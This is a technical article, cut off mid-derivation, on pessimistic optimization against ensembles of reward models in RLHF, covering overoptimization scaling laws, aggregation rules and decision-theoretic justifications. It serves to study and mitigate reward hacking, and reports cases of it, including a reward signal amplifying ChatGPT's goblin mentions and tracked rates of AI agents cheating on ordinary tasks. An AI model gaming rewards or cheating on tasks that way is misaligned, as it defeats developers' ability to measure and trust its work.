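# Pessimistic optimization against ensembles of reward models

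## What goes wrong when a language model is optimized against a learned reward?

Pessimistic optimization against an ensemble of reward models is a way to train or steer a language model when the scores that guide it contain errors. A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers train several reward models instead of one and optimize a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. The method is meant to address a particular failure in the standard way of training language models on human judgments.

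### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model can be treated as a policy π(y | x), which assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences, starting with a policy π₀ that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

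The first step is to collect preferences. The policy produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. These judgments are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the typical agreement rate among human annotators is 60 to 75%.

The second step turns the preferences into a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number r(x, y), and fit it to the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link between numbers and choices:

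P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

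Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the result. This is harmless with one reward model, but with five, the lowest score means little if the models' scales have different zero points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the fitting objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

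In the third step, developers train the policy to earn high scores while staying near its starting point:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation E is over prompts and the responses π gives to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π₀ would rarely give. The second term is the KL penalty, and λ sets its strength. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in many small steps.

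Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward model itself, and that developers want the policy to move away from π₀ wherever the improvement is real. The penalty discourages those departures as well as the bad ones.

### Best-of-n and the selection of errors

A second way to use a reward model needs no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Selection shifts the distribution of responses, so this method also has a distance from the starting policy, for which the standard measure is

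KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, while others report it as the distance itself. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and sixty thousand give 10. Each further nat requires roughly 2.7 times as many samples, so heavy optimization this way takes a lot of computation.

Best-of-n can illustrate the basic problem with a few invented numbers. Suppose the policy has produced four responses. Each has a true reward, which is the quality people care about, and a proxy reward, which is the score the system optimizes. The scoring error is the difference between them.

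| Response | True reward | Scoring error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.9 | 1.1 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The reward model's errors on these four responses average exactly zero, so it doesn't overrate them on average. Best-of-4 still returns C, the response with the largest positive error, even though C's true reward of 0.2 is below the average of the four. A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

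An unlucky draw of four proves little, but the effect is general. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Among responses with score s, the expected true reward is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true reward and the error both have mean zero and standard deviation 1, the fraction is one half, so half of any high score is error. With sixteen samples, the top score averages about 2.5, of which 1.25 is true reward. Selecting by true reward alone would give 1.77. Doubling the standard deviation of the error makes the result look better, because the top score rises to about 3.9, but the true reward of the chosen response drops to 0.8.

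Gao and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under the formula's assumptions, the true reward still rises with the score, only more slowly, so harder optimization wastes effort but never does harm. Experiments with real reward models gave worse results than the formula predicts.

### Overoptimization

When developers keep optimizing a language model against a fixed reward model, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward often rises for a while and then falls. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

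Measuring the true reward throughout optimization used to be impractical because people would have had to judge an enormous number of responses. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because they had defined the gold score as the true reward, they could track it at every stage without human judges.

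The gold score went up and then came down. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), after which each additional sample makes the expected result worse. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

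Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably increase the gold reward at that distance, so in effect it only stopped the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

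The true reward falls, although the formula for independent errors allows only a slowdown in its growth. They suspect this happens mainly because optimization changes the kind of response that the reward model has to score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, a reward model may learn to score length, which works until optimization produces answers far longer than any in the data. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that β shrinks as reward models grow, but the experiment did not isolate it.

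The design has since become the standard test bed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how the amount of preference data limits the gains from optimization. In their mathematical model, the best possible gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Once K exceeds about log M, raising it further does not increase the best possible gain and risks overoptimization. Even squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4.

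Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows either exact form. The theoretical limit applies to any procedure that uses the same comparisons, including ensembles. But it assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so it doesn't account for whatever a pretrained reward model can carry over from one response to another.

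Using a gold model as a stand-in for people ignores the ways labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also gave correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real training.

A production case shows the same mechanism without a gold model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company traced much of the habit to a reward signal it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. Training amplified this small, unintended scoring error, with mostly comic results. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its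 goblin mentions, though the habit also spread to responses outside it.

Reward hacking is the broader term for earning high scores in unintended ways. It remains unsolved as of late 2026, including when the reward comes from automated tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In its November reports, the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In an assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic states that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

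### From one reward model to several

The length example suggests where to look for a remedy. If the longer answer in the preference data is nearly always also the more specific one, one reward model might learn to score length and another specificity. Held-out comparisons of the same kind would not separate them, because both models would be almost equally accurate. But they would score a long answer with no content differently, and optimization against the model that scores length would produce such answers.

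Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure yields models that perform alike on data resembling the training set but differently elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues tested for it by training 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. Held-out accuracy varied little, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, but the models gave different scores to the responses that optimization produced. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a shorter workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, reports that even best-of-n favors outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree. The table of four responses would lead us to expect this, because selection picks the responses that one model overrates, and a second model with different errors need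 not overrate the same ones.

So disagreement between reward models might serve as a warning. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, that all score the same response. In the simplest recipe, used by Coste and colleagues, the members share their training data and settings and differ only in the random seed, which changes the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Ensembles commonly have five members.

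If we add two more reward models to the invented example, each with its own errors, response A might receive 0.6, 1.2 and 0.9 from the three models, B 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, and C 1.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with D still far below the rest. The first model alone would still choose C. But the other two give C low scores, so ranking the responses by their lowest score selects A, the best of the four. Pessimism here means replacing an uncertain score with a lower one before optimizing. Unlike the KL penalty, it can treat two equally unusual responses differently, lowering the score of the one on which the models disagree and leaving the other alone.

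A plain average of the three scores would also have chosen A, so the example does not yet show that caution is better than averaging. Both rules rely on the members making different errors. If all three had overrated C by 0.9, each would have given it 1.1, and their agreement would have looked the same as agreement on a response that deserved 1.1.

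## What do the pessimistic objectives compute?

Best-of-n and PPO need one number for each response, and an ensemble supplies several. An aggregation rule combines them. Write r₁, …, r_K for the scores that K members give to the same response, m for their mean and s for their standard deviation:

m = (1/K) Σ rᵢ

s² = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − m)²

| Rule | Combined score | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | none |
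| Median | the middle score | none |
| Minimum (worst-case objective) | min rᵢ | none |
| Variance-penalized objective | m − λs² | λ, in units of 1/score |
| Lower-confidence-bound objective | m − ks | k, a pure number |
| Low quantile | the score with a fraction q of the members' scores below it | q, between 0 and 1 |

Coste and colleagues compare the mean with the worst-case (WCO) and variance-penalized (UWO) objectives. Eisenstein and colleagues use the mean, the median, the minimum and m − s. The general form m − ks appears in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) suggest low quantiles or conditional value at risk, which averages the scores in the lowest fraction, for score distributions with heavy tails.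 An ensemble of five members has few quantiles to choose from, and under the usual convention its 25% quantile is the second-lowest score.

Here λ is the weight on the variance, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, which some papers also call λ.

The minimum has no parameter to tune, but the size of the ensemble acts as one. If the members' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the lowest of three scores averages 0.85 below the true reward, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54. The minimum's average penalty therefore keeps growing as members are added, while the penalty in the lower-confidence-bound objective levels off at k standard deviations.

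### An example with five members

In the earlier example with three reward models, a plain average chose as well as the minimum did. These invented scores separate the two:

| Response | Scores from the five members | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 4.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.8, 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 2.1 | −0.5 |

With λ = 0.5 and k = 1, the rules give:

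| Rule | A | B | C | Higher of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.90 | B |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.90 | A |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.70 | A |
| 25% quantile | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 | A |
| m − 0.5s² | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.89 | A |
| m − s | 0.94 | −0.10 | 1.76 | A |

The fifth member overrates B by 3.6. Averaging divides that error by five, but the remaining 0.72 is still enough to put B ahead of A. Every other rule picks A.

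The median does this without being pessimistic. It doesn't depend on how far away an outlier lies in either direction, so it works as long as most members are roughly right. If five members scored a response 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, the median would be 2 and the minimum 0.

When C is added to the candidates, every rule picks it, although it is the worst of the three. All five members give it similar scores, which are too high by 2.2 to 2.6. A stronger penalty would put A ahead of C only with λ above 56 or k above 11.5, and then only because C's scores happen to spread slightly more than A's.

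### Upward and downward disagreement

Both penalized rules give B a score below 0.5, which is the lowest score it received from any member. This happens because a score far above the others raises the variance as much as one equally far below.

Suppose four members score a response at 0.6 and the fifth at 0.6 + h. The variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 is then 0.6 + 0.2h − 0.08h², which rises until h reaches 1.25 and then falls. With m − s, the combined score is 0.6 − 0.2h, so raising the fifth score above the others always lowers the result. Penalizing a high outlier may be sensible if unusually high scores are usually mistakes, but the rule applies the same deduction when four members score a response highly and the fifth gives it a very low score. For example, the scores 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and −1.5 are B's scores reflected around their mean, so they have the same mean and variance and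 also receive 0.32 under the variance penalty.

Hahami and colleagues show how the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty relate to one formula, a kind of soft minimum:

R = −t · log[(1/K) Σ e^(−rᵢ/t)]

R approaches the mean as t grows and the minimum as t shrinks toward zero. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the same formula, averaged over that distribution, gives exactly m − s²/(2t), which is the variance-penalized objective with λ = 1/(2t). For other distributions, the variance penalty keeps only the first two terms of a longer series. The next term depends on skew, so the full formula gives B and its mirror image different scores, 0.81 and about zero at t = 1. The full formula's value also always stays within the range of the members' scores.

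Hahami and colleagues propose setting t equal to β, the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave no separate λ to tune. The resulting λ can be very large. With β = 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 in their main best-of-n comparison. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

They also estimate that, with five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the variance is about 71% of the variance. They divide by K − 1 when computing the variance, while Coste and colleagues divide by K. With five members, dividing by K − 1 makes the variance 25% larger, so λ = 0.4 with K − 1 is equivalent to λ = 0.5 with K.

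### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by a positive number a multiplies the mean, the median, the minimum, every quantile and the standard deviation by a. The variance grows by a². The two penalized objectives become

a(m − ks) and a(m − λas²)

The first ranks responses as before. The second behaves as if λ had changed to λa.

In the example, A beats B under the variance penalty when λ exceeds 0.15. If the developers divide all the scores by ten, the threshold rises to 1.5, and λ = 0.5 now selects B, whose penalized score is 0.120 against A's 0.100. The corresponding threshold for k is 0.22 at any scale.

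A value of λ therefore means little without the scale of the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the scores a rough scale by relating score gaps to win rates, but label noise shrinks those gaps. If annotators marked the wrong response at random in 25% of comparisons, no response would beat another more than 75% of the time on average. A reward model that matched those win rates would have no score gap larger than log 3, about 1.1, so a λ chosen for clean labels may not work for noisy ones.

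### Other estimates of the error

Disagreement between members is one way to estimate how wrong a score might be. Another is to fit an approximate probability distribution over the weights of a single reward model, as Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) do in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. This gives each score a variance Λ, and they subtract either kΛ or k√Λ from the score.

They combine the method with an ensemble by treating the members' errors as independent. The standard-deviation penalty is then (k/K)√(ΣΛᵢ), or k√Λ/√K if the variances are equal. Five members, each with a standard deviation of 1, give a penalty of 0.45k instead of k. This penalty estimates the error of the average score, so it shrinks as members are added, unlike s, which estimates the spread of the individual scores. It also doesn't measure disagreement between members, so it would be small even if five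 members gave very different scores, as long as each had a small Λ.

Another estimate looks at how well the preference data cover a response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward model's last internal layer, which represents each response as a list of numbers e. They compute

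U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M summarizes the same lists for the responses in the preference data, and b sets the width of the error bound. U is large when a response has features that are rare in the data. Computing U requires only one reward model.

### A common zero and a common scale

Each member's scores for a prompt can carry an arbitrary constant, C(x), and the example shows how much these constants matter to an ensemble. Subtract 3.5 from every score the fifth member gives for this prompt. Its predicted preferences don't change, but the scores become:

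| Response | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −2.5 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 |

Now the members seem to agree about B and disagree about A, and the minimum and both penalized rules switch to B. The mean ranks B above A by 0.3 with or without the shift, because the constant moves both averages equally. The median's ranking doesn't change under this particular shift. But if several members' constants are far enough apart, the median always returns the score of the member with the middle constant, and the minimum always returns the score of the member with the lowest, so each rule uses only a single reward model.

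Four members score A above B by 0.4, and the fifth scores B above A by 3.1. The predicted preferences give only these differences, so whether the fifth overrates B or underrates A depends on the choice of zero point.

With the term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to fix the zero, the members maximize

J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²]

where J(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry objective and η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints a plus sign before η, but the term has to lower the objective to have the effect they describe.) The extra term vanishes when the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite, so a gap of 1 becomes +0.5 and −0.5. Members trained on the same pairs then share a zero on those prompts. Nothing enforces it on new prompts, where the members have to generalize. The problem doesn't arise for reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether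 a summary is factual.

Members can also differ in scale. If one reward model's scores spread ten times as widely as the others', it dominates even the mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put scores on a common scale with (score − μ)/τ, where each member has its own offset μ and scale τ, estimated on data not used for training, search or evaluation. But a single μ for each member cannot remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. They decompose the average disagreement on a prompt into the variance of the members' constants for that prompt and the variance of their response-specific errors around the ensemble's average error. A penalty on disagreement includes both parts, although only the second concerns the responses.

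A test in *EvoLM* (2026), which combined five small language models as judges, suggests that mismatched scales can worsen an ensemble's judgments. Averaging the judges' scores gave 37.9% on a benchmark of judging quality, while the best of the other combination rules reached 46.2%. *EvoLM* attributes the gap to differences in calibration. That explanation is likely, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of calibration.

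Subtracting a reference response's reward, as in rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref), removes the constant C(x) exactly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues use the response that annotators preferred as the reference. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) instead subtracts the average score of a reference policy.

The objective then depends on the reference, whose own relative score is always zero. With B as the reference, A's lowest relative score is −3.1, so taking the minimum favors B. With A as the reference, B's lowest relative score is −0.4, so taking the minimum favors A. A poor reference can therefore be chosen over a better response.

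### The worst case for a response and for a policy

All the rules so far combine the members' scores for one response at a time. A developer can also average each member's scores over everything the policy produces and take the lowest of those averages.

Suppose two members score two responses. The first member gives them 2 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 2. A policy produces each response half the time. The minimum score for each response is 0, so averaging the minimums gives the policy a value of 0. But each member's average score for the policy is 1, so taking the minimum of the averages gives it a value of 1.

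The first value can never exceed the second:

E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)] ≤ minᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)]

Here E averages over the policy's responses. On every response, the minimum on the left is at most each member's score, so its average is at most each member's average, including the lowest. The two sides are equal when the same member gives the lowest score to every response the policy produces.

The gap appears because the response-level minimum guards against more reward functions, including ones that combine the first member's score for one response with the second member's score for the other. In the example, one such combination scores both responses 0, which neither member does. In research on robust sequential decisions, an uncertainty set is called rectangular if the worst case can be chosen separately for each situation and action. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under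 Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains that randomizing does not improve the best worst-case result for rectangular sets, although it can for less separable ones. Likewise, in the example, always giving the same response has a worst case of 0 under both definitions, but an even mixture of the two responses has a worst case of 1 under the policy-level definition.

Penalties behave the same way. In the example, each response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so m − s is 0 for both. Both members average 1 over the whole policy, so their standard deviation is 0 and the policy-level version gives 1. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, study a related problem, in which a learner uses past data to choose actions and rewards depend linearly on known features. They value a policy by its lowest average reward over a set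 of plausible reward functions. When each action has its own reward estimate and the set is a box, so that every estimate can be at its lowest at once, their rule reduces to a lower confidence bound for each action.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that their policy-level penalty is never larger than the average of the penalties on individual responses. They correctly conclude that this penalty is less conservative, but that alone does not make it better. A user receives one response, and in the example each ensemble member gives half of the policy's responses a score of 0. Whether errors on different responses should be allowed to cancel depends on what the developer wants to guard against.

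Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, soften the policy-level worst case by mixing it with an ordinary objective:

w · (value under a nominal reward model) + (1 − w) · (lowest value under any member)

The result depends heavily on the nominal model. In the five-member example with w = 0.4, B gets 1.94 and A gets 0.94 if the fifth member is the nominal model. If the first member is the nominal model, B gets 0.54 and A still gets 0.94. Yan and colleagues train a reward model with several outputs, each with its own estimated standard deviation, and use the output with the smallest estimated standard deviation as the nominal reward.

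### Inside best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n with an ensemble ranks the candidates by their combined scores instead of a single reward model's scores. Only the ranking matters, so lowering every combined score by the same amount would not change which candidate wins. A policy-level version would assign probabilities to the n candidates instead of picking one winner. Given two candidates with scores (2, 0) and (0, 2), it would choose each with probability 1/2.

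PPO uses the size of the combined score as well as the ranking. For a response y that the policy has just produced, the training reward is

R(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where R is the output of the aggregation rule. The members score fresh responses at each step, so the penalty changes as the policy moves. If training reached the exact optimum, the final policy would be proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β), and small differences in R could have large effects. Suppose π₀ gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1. With the mean, the optimal policy prefers B to A by about 20 to 1. With the minimum, it prefers A by about 55 to 1.

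A policy-level worst case can't be computed from a single response, because it depends on which member's average score is lowest. One method is to average each member's scores over a batch and use the member with the lowest average for the next update. In the two-response example, a policy that drifted toward the first response would train on the second member's scores, which would push it back toward the mixture.

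Zhang, Ton and colleagues avoid the search with a formula for the worst case. If g is the average difference in features between the policy's responses and the reference responses, the policy trains on

r(x, y) − b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The deduction is largest for responses whose features lie in the direction the policy is already moving, especially where preference data are sparse. It can also be negative, which gives a bonus to responses that pull the policy back toward the references. A penalty on each response's own uncertainty could never give such a bonus.

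## Which principles of decision under uncertainty support these objectives?

Every pessimistic objective lowers a score because the score is uncertain. The standard theory of rational choice gives no general reason to do this. A developer who wants the highest expected reward and has correct probabilities for how good each response might be needs only the mean reward of each response.

### The expected-reward benchmark

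Suppose the developer has a posterior over reward functions, which is a probability distribution that combines the preference data with earlier knowledge. For any one reward function r, a policy π has the value E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The KL penalty doesn't depend on r, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[r̄(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r̄(x, y) is the posterior mean of the reward for that response. The spread has dropped out. If one response is certain to be worth 1 and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3, the developer should prefer the second, which averages 1.5.

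*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) describes choices under model uncertainty as two-stage lotteries. The first draw picks a model, and the second picks an outcome from that model. A person who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between this lottery and a single draw with the same overall probabilities, so it doesn't matter to them how much of the uncertainty is about the model.

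A correct posterior also accounts for selection. Among responses with a posterior mean of 2, the true rewards average 2, no matter how many candidates the system compared before picking one. If an ensemble were a large, fair sample from such a posterior, penalizing disagreement could only reduce expected reward.

One Bayesian argument leads to a bonus for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues model the probability that a response is optimal as proportional to e^(r/β). Averaging that probability over the posterior gives an effective reward of β · log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean and equals m + s²/(2β) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Because it averages the exponential of the reward, it favors responses with a small chance of a very high reward. Hahami and colleagues reject this effective reward as a defense against reward hacking, but the argument shows that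 pessimism doesn't follow from treating the reward as a random variable.

Caution needs a further premise, and different premises support different objectives. The developer might have raw estimates instead of posterior means, or might care more about bad responses than about equally large gains. The posterior might be wrong, or the developer might dislike acting on unknown probabilities even when no better ones are available.

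### Overestimates and costly mistakes

Decision analysts have a name for the tendency of selection to favor overrated options: the optimizer's curse. The formula of Gao and colleagues for normally distributed errors also supplies the remedy, which is to move each estimate m toward the average true reward μ, and further when the estimate is less reliable. If V is the variance of the true rewards and v that of an error with mean zero, the estimate should drop by

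(m − μ) · v / (V + v)

With μ = 0 and V = 1, an estimate of 3 with error variance 1 becomes 1.5, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.1 becomes 1.82. The response with the more reliable estimate now ranks first, even though the developer is only maximizing expected reward.

When v is small compared with V, the deduction is close to v · (m − μ)/V. Among candidates with similar high scores, this is a variance penalty with λ = (m − μ)/V. Selection is therefore a fairly ordinary reason to use the variance-penalized objective, but only near the top of the ranking. For scores below μ, the correction raises uncertain estimates. Also, v must be the variance of the estimate's error, including any error the ensemble members share, not the spread of their scores.

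Another argument for pessimism applies when bad responses do more harm than good responses do good. A developer can then maximize the expected value of u(r), where the utility function u falls steeply for bad responses and rises slowly for good ones. With u(r) = −e^(−r), a response equally likely to be worth 0 or 3 has the same expected utility as a certain reward of 0.64, so the developer would prefer a response with a certain reward of 1.

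This adjustment would count the harm twice if the reward already measured how much each outcome matters, but Bradley-Terry scores measure the odds of winning a comparison. When a response's score drops from −1 to −5, its chance of beating a response with score 0 falls from 27% to 0.7%. The developer can't tell from that drop whether the response is dull or dangerous. Unequal losses are a good reason for caution where some mistakes cause serious harm, but the developer has to choose the right curve by judging the harm, because it can't be derived from the members' disagreement.

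### Maximin and sets of probabilities

Taking the minimum over the ensemble comes from a tradition that assigns no probabilities to the possible states of the world. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) analyzes statistical decisions using theorems about two-person zero-sum games. The statistician picks a decision and suffers a loss that depends on the true distribution of the data. A minimax decision minimizes the largest expected loss. For rewards, the same principle is maximin, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case reward.

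Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates maximin with sealed envelopes marked with the amounts they might contain. One might hold $2 or any of five larger sums, up to $500 million. Another holds either $201 or $202. Maximin picks the second because its smallest possible amount is larger. Sniedovich calls the principle extremely conservative and warns that it can lead to costly overprotection.

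If the members of an ensemble are the possible states of the world, maximin ranks each response by its lowest score. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a passage in which Wald considers minimax reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. An ensemble fits that condition only partly. When four members score a response at 2 and one scores it at 0, a developer has some reason to think 2 more likely, but taking the minimum discards that information.

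Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for partial knowledge of the probabilities. They start with Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, in which two urns each hold 100 red and black balls. Urn A holds 50 of each color, and the player doesn't know the mix in urn B. The player wins $100 by correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from an urn. People often have no preference between the colors but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these choices, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in urn B.

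A set of distributions does fit them. If the player considers any share of black balls from 30% to 70% possible in urn B, the lowest expected payoff for either bet on that urn is $30, compared with $50 for urn A. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by this lowest expected value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler show which preferences lead to the rule. Besides the usual conditions of ordering, continuity and monotonicity, they require two others:

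- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same constant lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them with known odds is at least as good as either.

A coin flip illustrates uncertainty aversion. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose which color to bet on has a 50% chance of winning with urn B, whatever its contents. Similarly, an even mixture of two responses with scores (2, 0) and (0, 2) has an expected score of 1 under either reward model. Maxmin expected utility, applied to a whole policy, therefore supports the policy-level worst case.

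Their theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when a utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions represent those preferences. The theorem shows that the preferences are coherent, but it doesn't show that acting on them earns more reward or specify which distributions belong in the set.

Whether a developer should have such preferences is a separate question. A language model answers millions of prompts. If each were a new urn, with a mix that varied independently and favored neither color on average, bets on unknown urns would win about half the time, and someone who paid to avoid them would lose money. Aversion to unknown odds makes more sense when the same unknown mix affects many answers, because the errors then don't average out.

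For an ensemble, a distribution over reward functions is a weighting of the members, and the rule uses the allowed weighting that gives the lowest average score. This is the mean if only equal weights are allowed and the minimum if every weighting is allowed. With five members and no weight above one half, the worst weighting puts one half on each of the two lowest scores, which gives conditional value at risk.

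The objective proposed by Yan and colleagues also fits this scheme. It puts a weight of at least w on the nominal reward model and the rest on whichever member gives the policy the lowest value. They argue that a pure worst-case rule tends to produce mediocre results everywhere, depends heavily on how well the developer has modeled the uncertainty set, and ignores the nominal model, which may be close to the truth.

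Robust optimization applies maximin to problems in engineering and planning, usually over a set of possibilities whose size the planner chooses. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's scores, and let k be a chosen multiplier. If the true reward may lie anywhere from m − ks to m + ks, the worst case is m − ks, which is the lower-confidence-bound objective. This value can be lower than every member's score.

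### An adversary that pays a cost

When the worst case is taken over a set of distributions, a weighting just inside the set counts fully and one just outside doesn't count at all. Hansen and Sargent, drawing on robust control theory, describe preferences in which an imaginary adversary may choose any distribution but incurs a larger penalty the further it is from the developer's own. This suits a developer who has a posterior but doesn't fully trust it.

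Let pᵢ be the developer's weight on member i, usually 1/K, and let qᵢ be the adversary's. With a cost of t per nat of KL divergence, the value of a response is

min over q: Σ qᵢrᵢ + t · Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

To find the minimum, define

Z = Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢ/t) and qᵢ* = pᵢe^(−rᵢ/t) / Z

The weights q* favor members with low scores. Taking logarithms in the definition gives

rᵢ = −t log Z − t log(qᵢ*/pᵢ)

Substituting this for rᵢ in the adversary's objective, the terms with pᵢ cancel and leave

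−t log Z + t · KL(q ‖ q*)

The divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −t log Z, or

R = −t · log E[e^(−r/t)]

This is the soft minimum from the previous section. Hahami and colleagues write β for t, which gives −β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

The result ranges from the mean to the minimum because the adversary's penalty for moving the weights depends on t. When t is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost equal, and when t is close to zero, the adversary can move them with almost no penalty. Putting all the weight on one of K equally weighted members incurs a penalty of t log K, so R is never more than t log K above the minimum. With five members and t = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.016. If a developer ties t to a KL penalty that small, the exact formula is practically the same as the worst-case objective.

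For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the adversary lowers the mean by s²/t and pays half that amount, s²/(2t). The result is

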